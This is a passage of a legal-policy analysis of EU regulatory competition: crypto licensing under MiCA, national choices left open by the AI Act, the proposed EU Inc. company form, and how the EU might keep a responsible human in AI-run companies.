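Since 30 December 2024, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has required crypto exchanges and similar businesses to hold a licence, though existing businesses could continue under national rules until the end of June 2026 at the latest. The financial authority of the state where a business has its registered office decides whether to grant the licence, which is valid across the EU. To operate in other member states, the business tells its home authority which ones, and it can start there after 15 days at most, without approval from the authorities in those states.

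A host authority can object only once it has clear grounds to suspect that a licensed business is breaking the rules. It must then tell the home authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency. If the problem continues, the host authority may take measures to protect customers, including stopping the business from operating in its territory. The home authority can then ask ESMA to settle the dispute.

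MiCA also requires more of a company than Centros did. A licensed business must provide at least some of its services in the state where it is registered, have its effective management in the EU, and have at least one director who lives in the EU. A company with software as its only director would be unlikely to get a licence, even if its home state's company law allowed such a company.

Malta had licensed crypto businesses under its own law since 2018, as its regulator notes (MFSA, 2025), and in January 2025, within weeks of MiCA's start, it approved the exchange OKX. The American exchange Gemini also got its licence in Malta, while its larger rival Coinbase got its licence in Luxembourg. Other regulators questioned how quickly Malta was approving applications, and in April 2025 ESMA decided to review how it had handled one of them.

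That July, ESMA published a summary that did not name the business. The reviewers found that Malta fully met expectations on staff and resources, largely met them on supervision and only partially met them on authorisation, according to BusinessNow, a Maltese business site. Malta had granted the licence while "material issues" remained unresolved. Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation* quotes the reviewers' finding that it was unclear why the regulator had not made the business correct key deficiencies during the application process.

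The MFSA, Malta's financial regulator, welcomed the review as confirmation that it was largely meeting expectations. The review did not cancel the licence, so the business could keep serving customers in all member states.

In September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian regulators (AMF, FMA and Consob) called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto businesses directly. Their joint paper, *European Crypto-Asset Markets' Framework*, notes that ten platforms handle 90% of crypto trading. The regulators accept that a platform may legitimately serve the whole EU from one state, but warn that this could make national supervisors compete with one another. They also argue that meetings and guidance among supervisors quickly reached their limits.

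France went further and threatened to refuse crypto licences granted by other member states. Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, the head of the French regulator, called this an "atomic weapon" and admitted that it was legally very complex, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-France threatens to block crypto licence 'passporting' in EU regulatory fight* (2025). MiCA, the EU's crypto regulation, has a procedure for dealing with irregularities at individual firms, but it gives her little basis for rejecting a licence just because another authority granted it too easily. PYMNTS's *France Warns Crypto Firms of Blacklisting Risk Under EU Licensing Rules* (2026) reports that she repeated the threat in May 2026, but said that carrying it out would be a "serious collective failure".

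The threat may have been most useful as pressure for central supervision, which the Commission proposed in December 2025 for all crypto businesses. On 9 October 2026 the national governments took a narrower position, under which only the most significant cross-border businesses would move to ESMA supervision immediately, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026).

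In November the European Central Bank supported moving all of them. CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026) reports that the bank also criticised MiCA's present test of significance, an average of 15 million active users in the EU over a year, because it misses businesses that have fewer users but trade or hold large sums. In December the European Parliament's economic committee chose to move only significant businesses, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026). The Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a final text.

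### Is the problem leniency or workload?

MiCA and the GDPR have the same text in every member state, but in practice a company deals mainly with one authority's interpretation of them. If that interpretation is lenient, the company can rely on it throughout the EU. Stricter authorities in other states have little effect on the company unless they can get that authority's decision changed.

An unsound business can get approval for the whole EU even if no authority is lenient. Suppose every financial regulator in the EU is equally careful and approves an unsound crypto business 5% of the time. If the business applies to five regulators that decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), and one approval lets it operate in all 27 states. Regulators can reduce this risk by telling one another about the applications they have rejected.

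There is fairly good evidence that Malta's regulator chose to be lenient. ESMA's reviewers rated its resources as fully adequate, so a shortage of staff does not explain why it left serious problems for later. An overloaded regulator would also be more likely to keep applicants waiting than to approve them quickly. The government had promoted Malta as a centre for crypto businesses for years, so it had a reason to want them licensed soon.

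But the review covered only one licence and did not compare Malta with other countries. MiCA was new, and a regulator that already knew some of these businesses could reasonably finish sooner than one starting from nothing. ESMA also addressed its recommendations to every national authority, according to Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations*, which suggests it did not think the weaknesses were unique to Malta. The three regulators that complained gave no examples of rules being read differently, and France had long wanted more power for ESMA.

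Ireland's case is harder to judge because a technology company can normally go on using personal data while an inquiry continues, whereas a crypto business without a licence must wait for one once any transitional period is over. A slow data protection authority therefore benefits the company about as much as a lenient one, whatever the reason for the delay.

Critics who think the Irish authority is lenient can point to the fines that the Board increased. In 2023 the authority also went to court to resist the Board's instructions to investigate Meta's companies further, and the EU's General Court ruled against it in January 2025. Ireland depends heavily on foreign technology companies for jobs and tax, so its government has reason to want them to stay. None of this proves that the authority, which is independent of the government, made its decisions to keep those companies in Ireland. It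 may have read the law differently from the other authorities.

Workload is also a plausible explanation. The GDPR gave a country of about five million people responsibility for companies with hundreds of millions of users. The Irish authority's annual budget was only about €2 million in 2014, but grew to more than €26 million by 2023. Its cases are complicated, and the companies can afford to contest every step. Its fines have since become some of the heaviest in the EU, including €310 million for LinkedIn in 2024 and €530 million for TikTok in 2025. But the first Grok case shows that the authority could act within weeks when it considered a matter urgent, so its priorities matter as well as its workload.

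The two explanations overlap, because a government that wants weak enforcement can give its regulator too few staff, but they call for different remedies. From April 2027 a new EU regulation will set deadlines for cross-border data protection cases, generally 15 months for an investigation. This should help with delay, but an authority can still meet a deadline with a lenient draft decision, which other authorities would have to challenge before the Board.

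## What the AI Act leaves to member states

The AI Act relies on national authorities to apply most of its rules, so one state's decision can affect the others. This is also true under the GDPR and MiCA, but the AI Act gives host states stronger means of resisting another state's decision.

The Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It prohibits a few practices, such as building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for choosing job applicants and AI safety components in lifts. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The Act places few or no requirements on most other software.

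### The same rules wherever a company is registered

The Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to providers and professional users outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. Registering in Malta or Argentina instead of Germany therefore doesn't change a founder's duties under the Act. The amended text is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the old and new versions by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

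One of those duties requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign a competent human to oversee that system. This would apply to a company run by software even if its home state's company law requires no human director.

The EU adopted the Act mainly under Article 114 of the treaty, which lets it align national rules for the internal market. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) cites the same article for the 2026 amendments. According to the Act's preamble, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. Spain therefore cannot require an extra safety test before a company sells high-risk hiring software there, or excuse a local company from the Act's paperwork.

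Article 114 lets a member state ask the Commission to approve a new, stricter rule only if new scientific evidence shows a need to protect the environment or the working environment, and the problem is specific to that state. Few AI problems are likely to be specific to one state.

It is less clear whether states may regulate AI systems on which the Act imposes almost no requirements. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the draft might prevent this. If a state banned AI companions for children, a provider could argue that the EU considered all AI systems and chose to leave most of them alone, and that the ban would undo that choice. The state could reply that the Act deals with certain risks and does not settle every question about childhood. Only the Court of Justice can decide between these readings. A law against certain conduct, such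 as manipulating children by any means, would be legally safer than one that singled out AI.

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so national choices there remain free.

### New dates for the high-risk rules

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to governments' delay in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. States should have named those authorities by August 2025, but the preamble doesn't give the number that missed the deadline.

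The harmonised standards are still mostly missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one as finished, on quality management. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mainly provided more time.

The postponement applies in every member state, including any that had prepared on time. Governments that were late to prepare helped to change the law for all 27 without passing legislation themselves.

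The main choices that remain national differ in how far they reach:

| National choice | Effect in other member states |
|---|---|
| Which private bodies may certify high-risk systems | Their certificates are valid there too |
| How to run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised testing scheme | Authorities there must take its reports into account |
| How to staff supervision and punish breaches | Leniency binds nobody else, but a ban can spread |
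| Whether police may use live facial recognition | No legal effect |
| Whether to protect workers more strongly | No legal effect on work done there |
| When someone must pay for harm caused by carelessness | Usually none, because the law of the place of harm applies |

### Which systems need a certificate

Most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list need no outside approval. A company that sells software for hiring, credit scoring or school admissions checks the system itself and declares that it complies, so the company has no reason to look for a lenient certifier.

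Private certifiers, which the Act calls notified bodies, are needed mainly for biometric systems and for AI in products that already require an outside check, such as many medical devices. A provider of a biometric system may check the system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications. If neither is available in December 2027, the provider will have to use a notified body.

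An organisation that wants to certify AI systems applies to the authority of the member state where it is established. That authority checks its independence, expertise and insurance, then notifies the Commission and the other states. They have two weeks to object if the organisation has a formal accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence. If any of them objects, the Commission decides. Once approved, the organisation becomes a "notified body", and a provider can generally choose any notified body in the EU. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public supervisor checks the system instead.

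A company that fails with a strict certifier could try a more lenient one. The Act makes this harder by requiring certifiers, which it calls notified bodies, to tell one another about certificates they have refused or withdrawn. This requirement does not help if the company goes to the most lenient certifier first.

A medical device wrongly certified in one country can reach patients in many others. The French company PIP sold breast implants under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, but filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, women in many countries had received the implants. PIP had deceived the certifier, so leniency alone does not explain the failure. But in 2017 the Court of Justice held that EU law had not generally required the certifier to make surprise visits or test the implants. The EU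 has since tightened its rules on medical devices.

### One certificate from a lenient body

Suppose that in 2028 a company in state A sells cameras that recognise gamblers who have asked casinos to turn them away. A notified body in state A, which has few specialists, reads the company's documents and approves the system without noticing that the company tested it mostly on light-skinned faces.

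The certificate can last four years, or five for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. Casinos in state B buy the cameras, and B cannot require a second certificate. Within months the cameras are repeatedly stopping dark-skinned guests who are not on the list. B can then act as follows:

1. B's supervisory authority evaluates the system against the Act, together with the national body that enforces equality law.
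2. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. It informs the notified body and, if the problem extends beyond B, the Commission and the other states.
3. If the company does not comply, B provisionally bans the system from its own market and sends the others its evidence.
4. Authorities in other states, including A, have three months to object. SpringLex's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure*, a reprint of the relevant article, gives a shorter limit of 30 days where the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions.
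5. If neither they nor the Commission object, the ban counts as justified, and the other states must also restrict the system.
6. If anyone objects, the Commission consults B and the company and decides within six months of B's notification. If it supports B, every state must withdraw the system. If not, B must lift its ban, according to the closing part of the article as reprinted by DATUREX, a German data protection firm.

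B is in a much stronger position than Denmark was in Centros, because B's ban applies while the dispute continues. B can also order measures against a system that meets all the Act's requirements but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, though the Commission reviews those measures too.

The weakness is that B acts only after guests have suffered. It also needs specialists who can find what the certifier missed, and it must deal with systems one at a time. It cannot reject every certificate from the body in A.

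Under *Article 37*, the European Commission investigates doubts about a certifier's competence and asks the responsible state to act. If the state does not, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the certifier's designation. The state must then ensure that any improperly issued certificates are suspended or withdrawn. Other certificates can remain valid for nine months if the authority in the provider's state confirms that the systems are safe and another certifier takes over.

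A state can also allow a particular high-risk system onto its market before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting lives. This permission is temporary and applies only in that state, but other states have 15 days to object.

### Supervision and fines

For ordinary AI systems, the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's lead authority. Each state supervises the systems on its own market, so a company based in Ireland and selling in Austria has to satisfy the Austrian authority as well.

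This gives a strict decision wider effect than a lenient one. If the Irish authority examines a system and does nothing, Austria can still ban it, and if nobody objects to the ban, Ireland has to act against the system too. A well-staffed authority in one state can therefore protect people in another with weak supervision, if the company sells the system in both.

States also write their own rules on penalties, within common ceilings. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. Governments may also use warnings and other measures. A company that faces light fines in one state can still face heavier fines in other states where it sells.

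### General-purpose models

The AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole responsibility for supervising general-purpose AI models. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies often build them into their own products.

Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office also supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both the system and the model. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. In April 2026 the division of these powers was still an open political issue, according to a Council negotiating paper published by Table.Briefings (2026), a German news service. National authorities kept supervision of several fields, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts.

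OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so the AI Office supervises ChatGPT. If a firm in Lisbon builds a hiring tool on one of those models, national authorities supervise the tool. They also supervise a Spanish school that uses ChatGPT to mark exams, because the school is not part of OpenAI's group.

A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must reply within four months and say whether it will act. It may decline, but must explain why. Companies can no longer look for a lenient national supervisor for the systems the Office supervises, but no national authority can act in the Office's place if it is slow.

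### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with an authority. Each member state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline, and can share one with other states. The AI Office may open another for the systems it supervises. The office must publish a list of planned and existing sandboxes.

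When a company finishes its time in the sandbox, the authority writes a report on what the company did and the test results. Supervisors and notified bodies must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their checks to a reasonable extent. A favourable report from a lenient sandbox could help a company in other states, but it is not a certificate, and a notified body can still refuse to issue one.

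Protection from fines may matter more. If a company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act. The wording does not make clear whether this binds authorities in other states, but a separate provision requires the Commission to ensure that taking part in a sandbox has the same legal effects throughout the EU, which suggests that it does. If so, one authority's mistaken advice could prevent fines in all 27 states. The company would still have to compensate anyone it injured.

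States can also compete to host tests outside sandboxes. Since the 2026 amendments, they may permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in products such as cars, trains, aircraft and machinery. A state that does so must require a testing plan and notify the Commission of its rules. The permission applies only within that state, but it could attract developers who would otherwise test elsewhere.

### Police cameras and workers' rights

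The Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places unless national law permits it. Even then, they may use it only for three purposes: finding missing people or victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. A member state can allow fewer uses than the Act does, or none.

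If France permits such cameras, German police gain no power to use them, so the decision could spread only if other governments follow France's example. The Commission's annual reports on how often authorities approve these systems may help those governments judge the French experience, though the reports leave out sensitive operational details.

The Act also lets states protect workers more strongly when employers use AI. The labour law of the state where people work generally applies, even if their employer is registered in a state with weaker rules.

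Spain legislated in this field before the Act existed. In 2021 it required employers to tell workers' representatives how algorithms that affect working conditions operate, and it presumed that delivery riders for online platforms were employees. That December the Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive, which covers both subjects. The timing suggests that Spain had some influence, but courts in several countries had already ruled on riders' status, so the Commission had other reasons to act.

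### Who pays for harm

Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In either case, the manufacturer can try to disprove the defect.

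The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have given similar help to people who sue because someone used or developed AI carelessly. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. Those claims now depend on national rules of proof.

National law also determines which losses people can recover compensation for. Suppose a credit agency carelessly enters the wrong data into a sound AI system, and a shopkeeper loses a profitable contract because nobody will lend to her. She cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, because the software was not defective and her loss was only financial. French law fairly broadly allows claims for purely financial loss caused by carelessness, while German law restricts them much more.

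A lenient rule of this kind cannot spread through company registration. Under the Rome II Regulation, the law of the place where the damage occurs usually applies, so an agency registered in Germany may be liable under French law for a loss in France.

The directive leaves member states one choice that could matter for AI. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A state may remove this defence for particular kinds of product if doing so is proportionate and in the public interest. That would protect victims covered by its law, even if the manufacturer came from a state that kept the defence.

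### Italy's general AI law

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, was the first broad national law on AI in an EU state after the AI Act. It allows lawyers and other professionals to use AI only to support their own work and requires them to tell clients about it. Judges must make the decisions in their cases themselves. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI, and spreading a harmful deepfake without the consent of the person depicted is punishable by one to five years in prison.

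The law also shows how much the AI Act limits a national parliament. The Commission commented on the draft in 2024 and asked Italy to bring it closer to the Act. The final text states that it creates no new obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the Act. Most of its distinctive provisions concern people who use AI, such as doctors and judges.

Even Italy's rule on children may be hard to enforce against a chatbot provider based in Ireland. The GDPR lets Italy require parental consent for processing the data of children under 14. But if the Italian rule adds a general condition for access to an online service, the provider could invoke the country-of-origin rule that blocked Austria's platform law.

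The EU did not adopt Italy's rules on professionals or children when it amended the AI Act in 2026. Similar deepfake offences in other member states would be weak evidence that they copied Italy, because a 2024 directive on violence against women requires every state it binds to make sharing intimate deepfakes a crime by June 2027.

### Denmark's proposed right to one's own likeness

In June 2025 the Danish government announced a plan to use copyright law against deepfakes. People would be able to demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice published without their consent, and to claim compensation under ordinary Danish rules. The protection would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for parody and satire. It would apply only in Denmark, so a Danish singer could not use it to have a video removed worldwide.

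In the autumn of 2025, before the Danish parliament had voted on the proposal, a draft Dutch bill proposed a similar right under the law that protects performers. The timing and the unusual choice of that law suggest that Denmark influenced the bill.

Since 2 December 2026 the amended AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if the provider intended this or failed to take reasonable precautions. It also prohibits using AI to make such images. The ban does not cover a fake advertisement in which a clothed actor praises a product, and it gives the person depicted no right resembling copyright. The amending regulation cites the spread of "nudification" apps as the reason for the ban, so the scandal over undressed images made with Grok is a more likely cause than the Danish proposal. The regulation leaves national remedies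 for protecting a person's image in place.

### Spain's agency and sandbox

Spain created a specialised AI supervisor, AESIA, by decree in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. Spain issued rules for a sandbox in November 2023 and chose 12 high-risk systems for the first round in 2025.

Other large states chose existing agencies instead of copying the idea of a new one. Germany's government chose its network regulator as the main supervisor, and Italy divided the work between its digital and cybersecurity agencies. The AI Act allows either approach.

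The sandbox is a more plausible example of influence, because the Act now requires every state to have one. But the Commission had included voluntary sandboxes in its proposal of April 2021, more than a year before Spain and the Commission presented the Spanish pilot. Britain's financial regulator had run a sandbox since 2016. Spain chaired the Council when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, which gave it a chance to promote the idea. But its own sandbox had not yet admitted a company, so Spain had no results to show the other states.

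## Ways to coordinate national choices, including the proposed EU Inc.

Spain and Denmark could influence other governments' AI laws only by persuading them. The EU can also coordinate national choices formally, by offering founders a common company form, making governments warn one another before they legislate, or setting minimum rules for every company. These tools require different degrees of agreement, and each still leaves some ways for one country's AI law to spread.

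### EU Inc.: a common form beside the national ones

On 18 March 2026 the Commission proposed EU Inc., a type of limited liability company that founders could choose instead of a national one. They could register one through a single EU website within 48 hours and for at most €100 if they used standard articles of association. Founders who wrote their own articles might wait five working days and pay more. The company would need no minimum capital. Before paying money out to shareholders, its directors would have to certify that its assets would still exceed its liabilities and that it could pay its debts for the next 12 months.

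The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) estimates that about 308,000 companies would use the EU Inc. form over ten years and save between €328 million and €440 million in administrative costs, or roughly €1,100 to €1,400 per company.

An EU Inc. would still be registered in one member state, chosen by its founders. Registration would give it legal personality, which the other states would have to recognise. It would also need its head office or main place of business in the EU, though not necessarily in the state of registration. Under Article 4 of the proposal, the regulation applies first, then the company's own articles of association. The law of the state of registration governs anything that neither covers, and each government designates the national company form whose rules apply in those cases.

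If two founders in Munich registered an EU Inc. in Dublin, the proposed regulation would determine how they appoint directors and transfer shares. Irish law would fill the gaps, or Estonian law if they registered in Tallinn instead. EAPIL's *The Proposed Regulation for an EU Inc. Corporate Legal Framework* concludes that the EU Inc. may be a single European form in name but still depend partly on national company law. It predicts that directors' liability, the protection of minority shareholders and insolvency will vary with the state of registration.

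Founders would therefore still have a reason to compare national laws, and the EU website would make registering in a distant state as easy as registering at home. For the companies that used it, EU Inc. would largely end competition over minimum capital and registration costs, but it might increase competition over the matters it leaves to national law. Host states would also have less room to resist. According to the proposal's preamble, the regulation would prohibit some national restrictions outright, so a government could not defend them under the Gebhard test.

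### How many governments must agree

The European Commission based the EU Inc. proposal on Article 114, the treaty article also used for the AI Act, so the Council can adopt it by qualified majority. That requires support from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Parliament must also approve it.

A legal challenge could upset this plan. In 2006 the Court of Justice held that the EU could not have used this article to create the European Cooperative Society, because the new form left national laws unchanged. Such a form has to be created under the flexibility clause, which requires unanimity. The Commission argues that EU Inc. does bring national laws closer together, because it is a harmonised form within each state's own legal order. EAPIL describes it as a self-standing framework that does not bring them closer together. If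 the Court took that view, a single government could veto EU Inc.

The proposal also deals with tax and employees' rights, which Article 114 does not cover. It would delay tax on employees' share options until the employees sell the shares, and determine which state's rules on workers' board seats apply. The Commission argues that these provisions only serve the regulation's main aim.

### Can software run an EU Inc.?

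An EU Inc. would need at least one human director, because Article 42 requires a board of "one or more natural persons", at least one of whom lives in the EU. Future directors must identify themselves electronically when they apply for registration and consent to taking the post. If state A let software manage its national companies, that permission would not extend to an EU Inc. registered there. Under Article 4, national law only fills gaps in the regulation, and there is no gap on this point. Directors may delegate their powers, but only to "individuals" who then have the same legal obligations, which seems to rule out formal delegation to a program. They could still use software to prepare decisions or carry them out.

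The founders and shareholders of an EU Inc. need not be human, so an AI-run company from state A could found one in state B, own all its shares and appoint a person as its only director. Shareholders may give directors binding instructions, so the parent's software could make every decision and the parent could send each one to the director as an instruction. She would have to refuse an order to defraud customers, but not one that was merely unwise. If she followed a lawful shareholders' resolution, she would not be liable to the company for any resulting loss. The parent could dismiss her at any time.

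Article 42 would thus give customers and prosecutors a person to look for, but it would not ensure that she controls the company. Whether outsiders could claim compensation from her would largely depend on national law. A court might hold that a standing instruction to obey a program conflicts with her duty to act with care, but the proposal does not settle this. The check at registration would not reveal the arrangement either, because it covers matters such as the company's name, its articles and the applicants' legal capacity, and does not require an authority to find out who will make the decisions.

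It is less clear whether an EU Inc. could exist without members. The company must record the name and address of every shareholder, and it may not issue bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate. But it may buy its own shares with money it could otherwise pay out, and the proposal's articles on such purchases set no upper limit. If the last shareholder sold all the shares to the company, nobody could vote, because shares that a company holds in itself carry no rights.

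A court might decide that the regulation requires at least one shareholder, since it gives the shareholders' meeting essential powers. If the court found a gap in the regulation, it would apply the law of the state of registration under Article 4, and the company could continue if that state allowed companies without shareholders. The company would still need a human director. If that director died or resigned, there would be no shareholders to elect a replacement, and the company could be unable to act lawfully.

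Because EU Inc. is optional, founders could avoid these limits by registering an ordinary company in state A with a program as its only director and relying on Centros in the other states.

### The Council's position and the dispute over workers

The Council of the European Union's *Regulation on the 28th Regime Corporate Legal Framework* (2026) records that ministers prepared to debate the proposal on 28 May 2026. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 23 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU Inc* (2026). It kept the 48-hour limit and the €100 ceiling but left out the Commission's proposed central digital register and insolvency chapter. Several governments had already objected during the Commission's consultations to including subjects beyond company law.

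EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026) reports that EU–INC, a campaign by startup founders, sees the lack of a central register as a risk because companies might remain divided among national systems. A central register could also have made it easier to notice one person serving as the nominal director of hundreds of companies. Authorities could still search for this because the national registers are already linked, but it would take more work.

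The main dispute is about workers' seats on company boards. In Germany, workers elect a third of the supervisory board once a company has more than 500 employees, and half once it has more than 2,000. Under the Commission's proposal, a newly founded EU Inc. would follow the rules of the state where it registered. If an EU Inc. with 3,000 employees in Germany registered in a state that gives workers no board seats, those employees would have none.

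The Council largely kept this approach. Governments could choose whether to apply a mechanism for companies that reach the threshold for worker board seats in another member state. Esther Lynch, who leads the European Trade Union Confederation, called the result "a loophole factory for multinationals". Defenders of the approach can reply that founders can already avoid German rules on worker board seats by using a foreign company form. EU Inc. would make that choice cheaper and better known, so the unions want protection written into the regulation.

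In January 2026 the Parliament called for a common company form with strong safeguards for employees. René Repasi, a German Social Democrat, has since written a draft report on the proposal (*Repasi Berichtsentwurf EU Inc*), but the responsible committee had still not voted in late October. Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) reported on 28 October that the plan had stalled in the Parliament because political parties and unions feared it would weaken workers' rights.

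The Parliament's calendar provisionally scheduled the full chamber to consider the EU Inc. plan on 12 November. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026), which covers the later of the two November sessions, names several laws put to the vote, but not EU Inc. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after the Parliament has adopted its position. Even if both sides agreed quickly, the regulation would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

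### Early warning of national laws

Directive 2015/1535 makes governments announce certain laws before they adopt them. It covers technical rules on products and on online services, and works as follows:

1. The government sends its draft to the Commission, which publishes it and forwards it to the other member states.
2. The government must then wait three months before adopting the law, a period known as the standstill.
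3. The Commission or another state may comment, or issue a "detailed opinion" that the draft would create obstacles in the internal market. A detailed opinion extends the standstill to four months for online services and normally to six for products.
4. The government must explain how it will respond to a detailed opinion. It can then adopt the law, because nobody has a veto.

The standstill can last 12 months if the Commission has already proposed EU legislation on the same subject, and 18 if the Council adopts its first-reading position during that time. A government can skip the wait in an emergency, for instance to protect public health.

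In CIA Security (1996), the Court of Justice made the procedure enforceable by holding that national judges must refuse to apply a technical rule that the state should have notified to the Commission but did not. CIA Security, a Belgian firm, had sued two competitors for saying that its burglar alarm lacked the approval required by Belgian law. The competitors asked the Belgian court to stop CIA from selling the alarm. Belgium had never notified the approval rule, so the competitors could not use it against CIA.

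In its 2000 Unilever ruling, the Court applied the same principle to an Italian law on olive oil labels. Italy had notified the law but adopted it before the standstill ended. A buyer had refused to pay for oil because the labels broke the new law. The Court held that the Italian judge should disregard that law, even in a dispute between two private companies.

The procedure covers many national rules on AI. The Commission used it, for example, to comment on Italy's AI bill. If state B wanted to require a human to check the answers of every online advice service, it would have to notify the Commission of the draft rule, and the government of state A could object. If B failed to notify the Commission, its courts could not fine an AI-run company for breaking the rule.

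However, the directive does not cover the kind of law that would create such a company. In CIA Security, the Court distinguished Belgium's rules on approving alarms from its conditions for establishing a security firm. Those conditions were not a technical rule, so Belgium had no duty to notify them. General company law similarly falls outside the directive because it neither describes a product nor specifically targets online services. State A could therefore let software manage companies without telling anyone first. The treaty's separate duty to consult the Commission about laws that distort competition might apply, but it has little force.

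The EU could extend the directive to company law, but courts enforce it by disregarding rules that a state failed to notify, and that penalty would work badly for companies. Disregarding a restriction frees traders from it, but to disregard a permission, a court would have to treat companies formed under it as invalid, and their customers and employees would suffer for the government's mistake. EU company law already limits the grounds on which a court may annul a company, partly to protect people who have dealt with it. A better penalty might be for the Commission to take the state to court and ask the judges to suspend new registrations.

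Even a well-designed warning would give the other states only a few months, while EU legislation usually takes years. They could not use that time to stop state A, but they could prepare their own rules, such as insurance requirements for any business that leaves dangerous work to software.

### Minimum rules for every company

The EU could prevent companies without a responsible human by forbidding every member state to create them. Member states would still have to recognize each other's companies, but no state could use that duty to make the others accept a company without a responsible human.

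The 2001 regulation on the European Company offers a model. It lets a company sit on the board if national law allows, but that company must designate a natural person to act for it there. France and Belgium have similar rules for their own companies and make that person as liable as an ordinary director. A directive could extend this principle to all limited companies by requiring each to name either a human director or a human who answers for its corporate director. Cyprus and Malta could keep corporate directors, but a chain of companies would have to end with a named person.

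The directive could require the named person to have the practical power to stop the software, which would prevent companies from appointing figureheads. It would also need a rule for vacancies, because otherwise a founder could register a company properly and then resign. For example, a court could appoint someone temporarily after 90 days and start winding up the company if nobody took over permanently. Burri's proposal would let host states ask for a responsible person, whereas the directive would place the duty on the home state and so avoid a conflict with Inspire Art.

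Article 50 of the treaty provides a suitable legal basis because it allows directives that coordinate the safeguards states require of companies to protect members "and others", which includes creditors. The ordinary legislative procedure applies, so opponents could block a directive only with 13 governments, or with at least four that represent more than 35% of the EU's population. Malta, Cyprus and Estonia could not block one by themselves, even if all three hoped to attract AI-run companies.

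If a qualified majority proved impossible, a group of at least nine states could adopt the rules among themselves through what the treaties call enhanced cooperation. This would help little, because the rules would bind only the participating states. If state A stayed out, they would still have to recognise its companies.

| Tool | Agreement needed | What it would close | What it would leave open |
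|---|---|---|---|
| EU Inc. | Qualified majority and Parliament, if Article 114 is the right basis | Software as a director of an EU Inc. | Recognition of AI-run companies in national forms |
| Notification of draft laws | None, as the directive is in force | Nothing permanently; it delays rules on products and online services | Changes to company law |
| A responsible human in every company | Qualified majority and Parliament | Recognition of companies without such a person | Competition over other company rules |
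| The same rule through enhanced cooperation | At least nine states, with the Council's authorisation and Parliament's consent | Formation of such companies in the participating states | Recognition of companies from the rest |

Central supervision, such as the AI Office's oversight of general-purpose models, would stop companies from choosing a lenient supervisor but would not change who may manage a company.

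The EU does not appear close to adopting a minimum rule on AI-run companies. Governments discussed a paper on AI and legal responsibility in the Council in October 2025, but "regulatory fatigue" among member states made new legislation unlikely. The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive and the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules also suggest that new legislation is unlikely. Only the Commission can formally propose a directive, and it has little reason to put political effort into a kind of company that no member state yet allows.

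### Should the EU wait for national experiments?

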